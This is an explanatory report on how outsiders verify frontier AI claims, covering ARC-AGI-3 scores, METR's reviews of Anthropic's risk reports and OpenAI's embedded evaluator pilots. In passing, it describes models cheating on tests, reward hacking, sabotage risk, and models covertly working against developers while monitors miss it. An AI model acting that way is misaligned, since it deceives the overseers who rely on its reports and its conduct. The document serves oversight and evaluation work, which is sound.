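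The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the latest version of the ARC-AGI test, a set of small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player must work them out by experimenting. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, because the designers wanted to test reasoning rather than knowledge.

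The designers also checked that the games differed from one another. If a single program could solve two games and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too alike. To make sure nobody could win by luck, the designers had software play at random for up to a million steps and required that it never finish any level beyond the introductory one.

Some of the games are public for anyone to practise on, but the official scores come from games that ARC Prize holds back. According to its testing policy, ARC Prize runs the models itself, with web search turned off, and publishes its testing software and settings. Readers can also watch replays of each move a model made.

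To test a commercial model, though, ARC Prize has to send the hidden games through the developer's computers. It requires the company to agree not to keep the data, but admits that some may leak over time, so it calls these games "semi-private". It plans to release a new version of the test about once a year. It also tracks the gap between scores on public and semi-private games, because a narrowing gap could be a sign of leakage. ARC Prize shares an even more restricted set, used for a public competition, with only a few trusted parties.

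If a test's public and hidden questions are similar, a developer can prepare a model for the hidden ones without seeing them. The developer can have a model invent huge numbers of comparable puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train on the successful reasoning. The ARC Prize Foundation believes something like this happened with its first two tests, whether or not anyone intended it. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the model correctly translated numbers into the colours that ARC puzzles use, although the prompt mentioned neither the test nor the colours. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation tried to make the hidden games less like the public ones.

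This is a more precise version of Marcus's complaint. Astra may have learned to handle unfamiliar games in general, or it may have practised on thousands of games like these. Success on hidden games makes simple memorisation unlikely, but outsiders would need to know much more about Astra's training to rule out practice on similar games.

ARC Prize isn't completely separate from the industry either. It announced donations from five AI companies alongside its programme of verified scores. It says that donors get no early access to the hidden games and no say over testing or publication, and that staff or board members with an interest in a company must stay out of decisions about it. Three academics review its methods but don't check every result. These protections are sensible, and the published replays mean readers have to take less on trust.

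ARC Prize doesn't always follow its own rules. Its policy caps the cost of any semi-private run at $10,000, but each of the twelve Astra runs it reported cost more than $17,000, and it didn't explain the exception when it published the results. The higher spending probably made the results more informative, but ARC Prize should state in its policy when it will allow this, because a weaker model might also do better with a bigger budget.

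A verified score may also be for a version that customers can't buy, as OpenAI's FrontierMath score for o3 was. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that the o3 preview scored 76 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 at an estimated cost of $200 per task and 88 per cent at about $20,000, while the later public version, o3-medium, scored 53 per cent.

### One model with two scores

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored below 1 per cent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported similar scores for the next generation, 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8 per cent. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 or 99.9 per cent, depending on the harness.

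ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains how the two harnesses differ. The standard harness is the same for every company's models. The model has to select what to write down as it plays, and can carry only those notes forward. The second harness, the Provider Adapter, uses features the developer designed for its own model. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the conversation when it gets long.

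The harness made more difference than the amount of reasoning. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even at the lowest effort setting, 34 points higher than its best result with the standard harness. The adapter also lowered the cost, from about $26,000 for the 62.7 per cent run to about $19,000 for the 99.9 per cent run.

OpenAI published the higher figure, and many people then compared it with Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the standard harness. The Next Web admits it made this mistake in its own launch coverage and says the fair comparison is 62.7 against 7.8. That is still an eightfold improvement, which is impressive even without the mismatch.

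There is a reasonable case for either harness. A shared one is better for comparing companies, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. But the people who played the games could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier, so a model that keeps its reasoning from move to move is closer to their situation than one that has to rely on notes. The adapter score is also useful for judging what a customer can achieve with Astra because, as The Next Web points out, any developer can use the features the adapter relies on.

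The same issue came up in November, when OpenAI and Anthropic released new models within eight days of each other. Mowshowitz gives the scores in two commentaries, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

| Model | Standard harness | Set-up adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Not given |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
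| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | Does not apply |

GPT-6.2 Astra leads Fable 5.2 by 21 points when the highest score given for each model is compared, but Fable 5.2 leads by almost nine points when both use the standard harness. The second comparison is fairer because the harness is the same, but it doesn't show which model would score higher if each had a harness designed for it. Fable 5.2 might also gain a lot from one. NVIDIA built a harness that let an older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, complete every level of the public games, when it had previously scored only 30.2 per cent. Results on the public games are weaker evidence, though, because anyone can study those games while designing a harness.

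Chance may also have affected the ranking, because ARC Prize runs each setting only once. On the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2 per cent with its reasoning effort set to "none" but only 17.5 per cent when set to "low". A little reasoning may have made the model worse at these games, or one of the scores may have been unusually high or low by chance. Without repeated runs, readers can't tell how much of Fable 5.2's nine-point lead is due to chance.

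### Fewer moves than the median player

ARC-AGI-3 is more useful than most benchmarks for comparing models with people, because ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public who weren't selected for skill at puzzles. The human baseline for each level is the median number of moves needed by those who finished it. With the adapter and the highest effort setting, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about 52 per cent fewer per level on average.

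The baseline leaves out people who failed to finish a level, which makes Astra's result more impressive. When ARC Prize says that people can solve all the games, it means that some people can solve each game, and a typical person might well get stuck on some of them.

Counting moves also favours the model because it can reason at great length between moves without penalty. ARC Prize chose this measure because it wanted to know how much experience of a game a player needs before understanding it. Astra learns faster than the median successful player by that measure, but people cost far less. ARC Prize paid them about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one completed, while a full run of Astra cost thousands of dollars.

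ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness, where it could write and run its own code. For a maze game with guards and patrols, the model wrote separate programs to navigate, fight and predict where the patrols would go. The results show what Astra can do with good tools, but ARC Prize warns against comparing them directly with the human results, because the people had no such tools.

ARC Prize had expected that models would still need many more moves than people after learning to solve the games, and it acknowledges that it was wrong. It calls Astra's performance a major milestone but is "not claiming that it is AGI". The foundation said when it launched the test that even a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it hasn't changed its standard after the fact. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of ordinary life, and they leave many human skills untested. ARC Prize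 is now considering how to test open-ended invention and whether a model can improve itself.

ARC Prize describes its tests as measuring the remaining gap between AI and AGI, and replaces them as models improve. Retiring a test once models can pass it is sensible, but a critic could keep doing this forever and never concede that AGI had arrived. To avoid that, someone would have to say in advance which set of results would be enough. ARC-AGI-3 specifies what counts as beating the test, but not what else a model would have to do to count as AGI.

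### The dispute in Nature

Academics had argued about this earlier in 2026. Chen, Belkin and colleagues published an essay in the journal Nature, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*. Part of their evidence was that models had passed the Turing test, in which a person exchanges messages with a hidden partner and guesses whether the partner is human.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in the same journal and then published a longer version of their argument. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* says that claims like this one depend on changing the meaning of AGI. They say the term originally meant flexible and reliable competence in a wide range of environments, including unfamiliar ones. They think some people have since weakened it to mean good benchmark scores, or the ability to do a large share of paid work.

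They also distrust the Turing test because simpler programs have reportedly passed it. One was the chatbot Eugene Goostman, which they say fooled gullible judges with superficial conversational tricks. Altmeyer and colleagues raised the same kind of objection about maps inside models. The objection is a good reason not to rely on the Turing test alone, though a judge who knows the usual tricks can make the test much harder.

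More fundamentally, Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that the same behaviour can come from very different processes. In the 1960s, researchers trained pigeons to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without. The pigeons could do this even with pictures they had never seen, but nobody concluded that they could reason flexibly about people. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite an experiment in which language models and people judged the reliability of news sources. The models and people often reached the same verdicts, but the models stayed confident when people became cautious because the evidence was thin or conflicting.

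The news experiment is the stronger of the two examples because it shows a difference in behaviour that matters in practice. A model that answers easy cases correctly but is overconfident in hard ones will eventually cause trouble, and outsiders can test for that overconfidence. The more general point, that the right behaviour might come from the wrong process, is much harder to turn into a test. If no behaviour could count as evidence of general intelligence, a developer could never show that its model had it, and the critics' position would be as hard to test as Brockman's.

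Quattrociocchi and colleagues name several things a general intelligence should be able to do, including coping with unfamiliar situations, pursuing goals by itself and catching its own mistakes. ARC-AGI-3 tests the first two in a limited way, and GPT-6 Astra did very well on it. Much of the evidence they give for the weakness of AI is now old, including 2023 studies of workplace automation and a 2025 forecast that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years. Such forecasts also depend on how quickly businesses adopt AI, which doesn't measure how intelligent it is. Their objection to relying on benchmarks is still reasonable, since ARC Prize itself says that a perfect score on its test doesn't prove AGI.

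Part of the dispute is about facts, such as how reliably models handle new situations, and better tests could help settle that part. The rest is about what "AGI" should mean. Two people could agree on all of Astra's results and still disagree about whether to call it AGI, because one requires only that a model match an ordinary person on most problems and the other requires that it have no serious weaknesses.

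### Mathematical proofs that anyone can check

Developers can avoid much of this argument by making narrower claims. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 papers by a model it had not released, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. The model's training data matters less here than for a benchmark. If a problem was open, nobody had published a full solution for the model to memorise, and whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on how the model found it.

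The Xena Project, which encourages mathematicians to use the proof-checking language Lean, reported in November that about 45 per cent of the papers (roughly 325) came with proof code that a computer can check. Anyone can download the code and run the checker on every step without needing access to the model or having to trust OpenAI. A mathematician still has to confirm that the theorem in the code matches the original problem, but the statement of a theorem is usually far shorter than its proof.

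The remaining papers, about 400, need human readers. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reported that the company had found a sign error. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a small number, but only one day had passed, and specialists can take months to check a difficult proof by hand. "Progress" on a problem can also mean anything from a major advance to a minor special case, so a mathematician has to judge how much each partial result is worth.

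Outsiders can't check how often the model failed. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. If so, it solved or made progress on about 9 per cent of them. But OpenAI is the only source for the number of problems and attempts. If the company had actually tried 40,000 problems to get the same results, the correct proofs would still be correct, but the success rate would be below 1 per cent.

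The success rate matters a great deal for a claim about intelligence. Someone who solves one open problem in eleven at the first attempt is a very different mathematician from someone who solves one in a hundred. People deciding whether to use the model will also want the rate, to estimate how likely it is to solve their problem and how much the attempts will cost.

The papers also provide little evidence about how general the model's abilities are. They are strong evidence that it can do research mathematics, but a definition of general intelligence like the one in OpenAI's Charter covers most paid work, which often has no equivalent of a proof checker. For example, lawyers can disagree for years about whether a contract was well drafted.

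OpenAI could allow others to check the success rate without releasing the model. It could ask mathematicians to choose a few hundred open problems and keep them private until the test began, then let an outside observer record every attempt, including failures.

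## What outside reviews have found and changed

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports since 2025, usually with access to evidence the company did not publish. It published two versions of its review of one section of the February 2026 risk report and listed the evidence behind them, so readers can see in some detail what a reviewer with such access can add.

In that section, Anthropic briefly argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development (R&D). A model that could do research without people might speed up work on dangerous technologies, including more powerful AI. Anthropic believed that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating R&D in the fields that matter most, and that this was enough to consider the risk low for now. It looked mainly at AI research, which it understands best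 and treats as an early sign of what models can do in other fields.

### A survey in place of tests

Anthropic could show the limits of Claude 3.7 Sonnet by citing programming tests that the model failed. It could no longer do this for Opus 4.6, because most of the company's tests of autonomous work had become saturated, meaning too easy to show the model's limits. Hjalmar Wijk had raised the same problem in November 2025, in comments on the Opus 4.5 card that wunan reposted on LessWrong. Outside testers face it too. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure in public models.

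Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could stand in for an entry-level researcher at the company within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed it could.

METR obtained the survey questions and explains in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) why the answers are weak evidence. The lowest answer available to staff was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people who each thought the chance was 40 per cent would have ticked the same box as sixteen who thought it was zero, but only the second group would support a claim of very low risk.

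Five of the 16 initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them because their answers implied more risk, and concluded that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It would not have contacted someone who misread the question and chose the lowest-risk answer, so the follow-ups could correct mistakes in only one direction. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it received only summaries of the conversations.

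The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Anthropic told staff at the start that the survey was one of its main inputs on "ruling out or in" the need for stricter safeguards, and it put the key question in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR considered the wording and the small number of participants minor issues.

It was more worried about whether people can answer such questions accurately at all. In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers took 19 per cent longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. Bowley (2026) points out in *METR's developer productivity research* that the developers thought AI was speeding them up. A later round suggested that AI now saves time, but METR (2026) considers the data from that round very weak evidence of how much. Developers who took part in both rounds took an estimated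 18 per cent less time with AI, but the true figure could be anywhere from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more.

The developers in the trial had overrated AI's help. If Anthropic's staff did the same, their doubts about Opus 4.6 would be more reassuring, so the trial doesn't show that they underestimated the model. But in the survey they also had to guess what the model could do with tools nobody had built yet, and METR especially doubted that people could judge this for a model they had barely used.

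### Where METR agreed and disagreed

METR rated five claims from Anthropic's argument.

| Anthropic's claim | Reasoning | Information given | METR's view of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not at or very close to full automation of R&D in key fields | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not rated | Uncertain |
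| The risk of catastrophe from the model automating R&D is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| The risk would also be very low if every developer had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Not rated | Agree |
| If Anthropic becomes less confident about the model's limits, it will need fuller risk reports | Sufficient | Not rated | Agree |

METR accepted every claim except the second, which is the step from the evidence to the conclusion. It objected that AI could speed up research dramatically without automating all of it, for example if models did the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction. Anthropic also gave no explicit argument that dangerous automation would show up in AI research before it showed up in a field such as biology. METR thought it probably would, but lacked the expertise to check.

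METR still accepted the conclusion, mostly because of evidence that was not in Anthropic's report. METR's own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do such work, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. With only the evidence in the report, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic.

The private evidence Anthropic gave METR helped less. It included an internal review of the report, some results from Anthropic's monitoring for faster progress, and examples of mistakes that Opus 4.6 makes. METR also had five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, and answers to more than two dozen questions, both from an earlier review. METR found some of this reassuring, but said it would still have needed evidence from outside the company to conclude that the risk was very low.

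### What Anthropic agreed to correct

METR sent Anthropic two versions of its review on 27 April 2026. The original assessed the report as it stood, and the updated version accounted for changes METR expected Anthropic to make in response. METR (2026) recommends that people read the original.

The more serious correction concerned the survey, and nobody could have found the mistake by reading the report. Anthropic had told METR privately that one of the five people it followed up with never directly answered the question about the threshold. Anthropic believed that this person "was clearly answering something different", and had counted the missing answer as a no. In METR's more accurate version, fifteen participants put the chance below 50 per cent after the follow-ups and one did not directly answer.

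The other correction concerned a single word. Anthropic had asked staff about "modest" improvements to the software around the model but left out "modest" when it reported the result. A participant might have thought that modest improvements would not be enough but that a major effort would, so the omission made the result sound slightly more reassuring than it was.

These corrections improved Anthropic's description of the survey but did not make the survey stronger evidence. They removed two of the nine issues METR had raised. The remaining seven included four that METR considered significant, such as the answer option that covered everything from 0 to 50 per cent. In both versions, METR judged that the conclusion was right but that the evidence in the report was inadequate to establish it.

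The review also came too late to affect the release of Opus 4.6, which the public was already using when METR officially began on 6 March. When METR finished, it had to explain that its findings did not apply to a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview.

METR recommended that future surveys use neutral wording, include more participants and offer an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)". It also wanted Anthropic to report other signs of faster progress, such as how efficiently its algorithms use computing power. Later in 2026, Anthropic put more weight on how fast its models were improving. It had already been monitoring this in February, so the change can't be attributed entirely to METR.

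### The reviews of the sabotage reports

METR had already reviewed two reports in which Anthropic assessed the risk that its models would sabotage people's work. For the first, on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions and answered follow-up questions in writing and in conversation. Both the report and the review went through several revisions. METR (2025) agreed in October that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low and found the redactions justified on balance.

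METR had to assume that Anthropic was answering many of its questions in good faith. METR warned that its own practices "would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review".

The second report concerned Opus 4.6. METR reviewed an unredacted version dated 11 February 2026 and a revised one dated 3 March. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it thought several supporting claims were weak without more analysis. METR was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

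Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, could have requested an outside review of the next risk report, published in August. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, criticised the Trust for not doing so. METR later reviewed two sections anyway. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe a fairly light review based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication but made no redactions, and METR did not change any conclusions while the company checked the text.

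### How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research

METR had much more access when it studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Over 11 weeks from August to October 2026, a small team examined test scores for unreleased models, figures on staffing and the computing power used for training, and employee surveys. The team also interviewed about 15 people. The main result was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

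The result matters because of a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), a model reaches this threshold when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The speedup must also plausibly be due to AI rather than, for example, more computing power. This definition covers the case METR raised in April, in which people still direct the research but AI makes it much faster.

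Anthropic's statements about its pace varied over the autumn. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August risk report. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds an estimate from the Opus 5.5 card.

| Source | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| August risk report, public version | Significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
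| August risk report, private version | Central estimate just below 2, but "plausible" that it exceeds 2 |
| Opus 5.5 card, September | At least 1.5 |
| Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| METR's assessment, November | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR |

The public and private versions of the August report can be compared directly. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, which is not meaningfully different from 2 given the uncertainty. Anthropic also thought its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, so the public wording was defensible. But that wording would have made readers think Anthropic was more confident of being below the threshold than it was. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more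 informative.

In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the longer assessment, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low. It also thought the models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold by then. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the private evidence, concludes from METR's findings that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

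The published figures aren't enough for readers to check METR's conclusion that progress at Anthropic had become about twice as fast. In its main analysis, METR used a score that combines many benchmarks and found that it had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. The conclusion also depended on evidence that readers can't see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster.

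The redactions particularly affect the second condition. METR estimates that about 80 per cent of the current speed-up is due to AI, but calls the estimate subjective, and Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted the reasons for it. Anthropic had a similar difficulty with Mythos Preview, whose gains it attributed to human research. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that the company called its interviews with the people involved its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it was least able to back up publicly.

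Anthropic staff also gave much higher numbers for their own work, saying in informal polls that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The figure could still be consistent with a doubling in the pace of progress, because progress also depends on computing power. Cotra estimates very roughly that AI would have to make researchers about ten times faster to sustain a doubling.

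Anthropic has also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated from this that coding tools alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output, assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree.

Most people will have seen only a short version of METR's finding. The news agency AP (2026) summarised it as Anthropic developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, and left out that the finding applied only to well-defined tasks. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for applying its scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to determine the exact speed-up. He also acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

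### What four companies would share

Most of METR's reviews involve a single company, but in early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a pilot assessment of the models they use internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw written reasoning, along with private information about what the models could do and how staff used them. METR had more access to models than it did at Anthropic in the autumn, when it neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models.

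METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company then decided which of its private information METR could publish. The companies had no right to approve the public report itself, which METR considered an improvement on earlier arrangements. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made small edits in response to their comments.

To get all four companies to take part, METR let any company withdraw silently before approving the release of its private information. Readers therefore can't tell whether other companies began the exercise and left. METR also decided which redactions were important enough to mention, and it didn't mention the removal of some colourful supporting details. It admits that its need for good working relationships affected some decisions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it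 tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

The pilot shows that competitors will give one evaluator access to unreleased models at the same time, at least when each can withdraw without public disclosure. It is less clear how many companies would have accepted METR's terms if withdrawals had been public. OpenAI has since begun its own pilots with embedded evaluators.

### Whether companies act on what outsiders find

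The reviews of Anthropic's reports led to better wording, but outside testers also report dangerous behaviour that calls for a new safeguard or a change to the model. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, looked for public evidence that companies respond to such findings.

The study's researchers collected 449 reports on frontier models, published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations, and identified 1,120 separate findings in them. Of these, 211 were adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate a credible safety hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks, and 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk.

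For each of the 179 findings, the researchers looked for a specific and proportionate response from the company, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had documented it publicly and explicitly attributed it to the finding. They found no such response to 154 of the findings (86 per cent). They also found that 40 of the 211 adverse findings had been taken up in policy, but only one case involved binding action.

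Companies did not necessarily ignore the 86 per cent of findings with no recorded response. The study would count no response if a company fixed a flaw without saying so, or announced a new safeguard without crediting the tester. The true response rate is therefore probably higher than 14 per cent, but nobody outside the companies can say how much higher. A company may also have already known about a problem, or had good reason to think the tester was wrong. Outside testers do sometimes revise their own results, as METR did when it removed reward hacking from its estimate for GPT-5.4.

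This is a problem in itself, because a tester who never hears back can't check whether a fix works. The Belfer researchers compare AI with food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommend formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and checking the fixes. Developers could start more simply by listing each outside finding in the next model report and stating whether they accepted it and what they did.

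### Reasons for METR and Anthropic to agree

METR accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion about catastrophic risk in both sabotage reviews and both reviews of automated R&D. The simplest explanation is that Anthropic was right. Another is that METR saw mainly what Anthropic chose to show it and would have disagreed if it had seen everything.

The first explanation is well supported for Opus 4.6, because METR relied on its own tests and on months of public use, neither of which Anthropic controlled. But anyone could have drawn much the same conclusion from this evidence without seeing the private material. The evidence also didn't exist on the day of release, so it couldn't have helped anyone decide whether to release the model.

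The second explanation is harder to dismiss for the October 2025 review because METR admitted that it took many answers on trust. METR also depends on the companies in other ways. It says in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment for its evaluations but that companies have given it access to models and free use of them. Of the 15 evaluation reports listed there, METR produced 12 in partnership with a developer. The other three were about DeepSeek and Qwen models.

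Even so, Anthropic gave METR material that weakened its own case: the survey questions, the fact that one participant had not answered, and the private estimate that its research might already have doubled in speed. It also let METR publish the resulting criticism, although it had the right to veto the April review. This is good evidence that Anthropic was not trying to deceive METR about those particular claims, but it doesn't show that METR saw everything relevant.

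Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it gives evaluators deep access and has them share their evidence and conclusions because it can't publish everything relevant to safety. For this to work, readers need some idea of which requests, if any, Anthropic refused. Anthropic could decline individual requests during the autumn assessment, although METR got more than it had expected. Even a list of the general subjects of any refused requests would help readers judge whether METR had seen the evidence most likely to change its mind.

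An outside reviewer's agreement with a developer also means less when the claim is easy to judge. Reviewers needed little private evidence to conclude that Opus 4.6 had not automated a whole field of science. When Anthropic's estimate came close to a threshold in August, METR's judgement differed from the company's public wording, and readers could not see most of the evidence that would have helped them decide between the two.

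## What access and legal powers outside reviewers have

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's findings before publication. OpenAI let METR report an unusual amount of cheating by the model, but readers could not tell whether OpenAI had blocked any other findings.

Developers promised better terms that September, after details emerged of the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic pledged to host embedded evaluators with the same access as employees, and on 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI announced pilots with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two, METR and Apollo Research, had often tested its models before. The others were Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that studies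 how models behave, and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside them.

| Assessor | Task | Scale | What it may see | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | Two public reports; OpenAI may request redactions |
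| METR | Look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed | One training run, the largest of its kind at OpenAI | Versions of the model from that run, transcripts and monitoring records | Takes no payment; sets its own priorities within the run |
| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Six weeks on site | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | Takes no payment; has editorial control, with two restrictions |
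| Goodfire | Help to monitor and debug training | Continuing collaboration | The models' internals | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers; will also publish what it learns |

OpenAI says the pilots fulfill commitments it made under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible but notes that the company did not mention Altman's pledge, which went much further.

### What they may see

The assessors get some of the material that OpenAI's researchers use, including source code, training data and checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different stages of training). With these, they can investigate explanations that readers can't rule out from a system card alone. For example, if a new model does better on alignment tests, the assessors can look at earlier checkpoints to see when the improvement began and whether that was also when the model started to recognise that it was being tested.

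METR's assignment is limited to the chosen training run, but within that run it can decide what to look for and design its own experiments. If it finds serious misbehaviour that OpenAI's monitors missed, this will cast doubt on those monitors elsewhere too. Readers will learn less if it finds nothing, because other runs may have gone differently. OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to a second assessment, in which METR would examine its monitoring.

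Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, along with the models' raw written reasoning. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more access during the six-week pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to agree. Transluce will then publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

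METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic is the best available guide to how that company treats evaluators in practice, though it began before the September pledge. METR got private figures and interviews with staff, but did not use the unreleased models. In OpenAI's pilots, evaluators get more access to models but less to staff. Each arrangement suits some claims better than others. An evaluator can learn how fast a company's research is moving without using its newest model, but has to use that model to find out whether the model hides its abilities.

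Within three weeks, Apollo and OpenAI disagreed about the scope of Apollo's pilot. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization" of the initial access the company intended to give, and said he was disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence the decision while talks continued. Faisal (2026) reports both statements in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*.

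OpenAI's announcement partly supports Apollo's complaint. For the first stage alone, OpenAI promised access to several kinds of evidence, including selected public and unreleased models, monitoring systems and behaviour the monitors had flagged. That is clearly more than one part of one model's training. Chen may still be right that Meinke misdescribed the offer, and OpenAI may widen it as talks continue.

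The scope matters because Apollo is supposed to assess its four claims about models subverting their developers. With records from one part of one model's training, Apollo could check whether that part had rewarded subversion, but not whether models had attempted subversion when OpenAI's staff used them, which is another of the four claims. Nightingale, a nonprofit AI safety group, concluded that the access offered was not enough to assess Apollo's claims. Even before this dispute, Apollo had said that the pilot's terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

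Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded assessments cover at least three areas: how the developer monitors the AI agents it uses internally, what security controls and permissions those agents have, and whether the models are aligned. OpenAI's pilots are mostly about monitoring and alignment, which leaves a gap in the second area. A model that behaves well in tests may still be dangerous if the company gives it permissions it does not need, and an evaluator who studies only the model would miss this.

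### Whom they may question

Employees may know things that a company's documents leave out, such as that everyone on the team considers a test broken. The hypothetical developer that wrote five sets of 50 questions and published only the most convenient score might keep poor records of the other four sets, but an evaluator could learn about them in a few minutes from the person who ran the tests.

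Apollo may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If another employee approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation. An employee who wants to report something embarrassing would therefore have to let the company know first, and might decide not to report it.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She also objected that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, an OpenAI manager, added that the company was giving assessors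 deep access to the tools and models that matter most for assessing its main safety claims.

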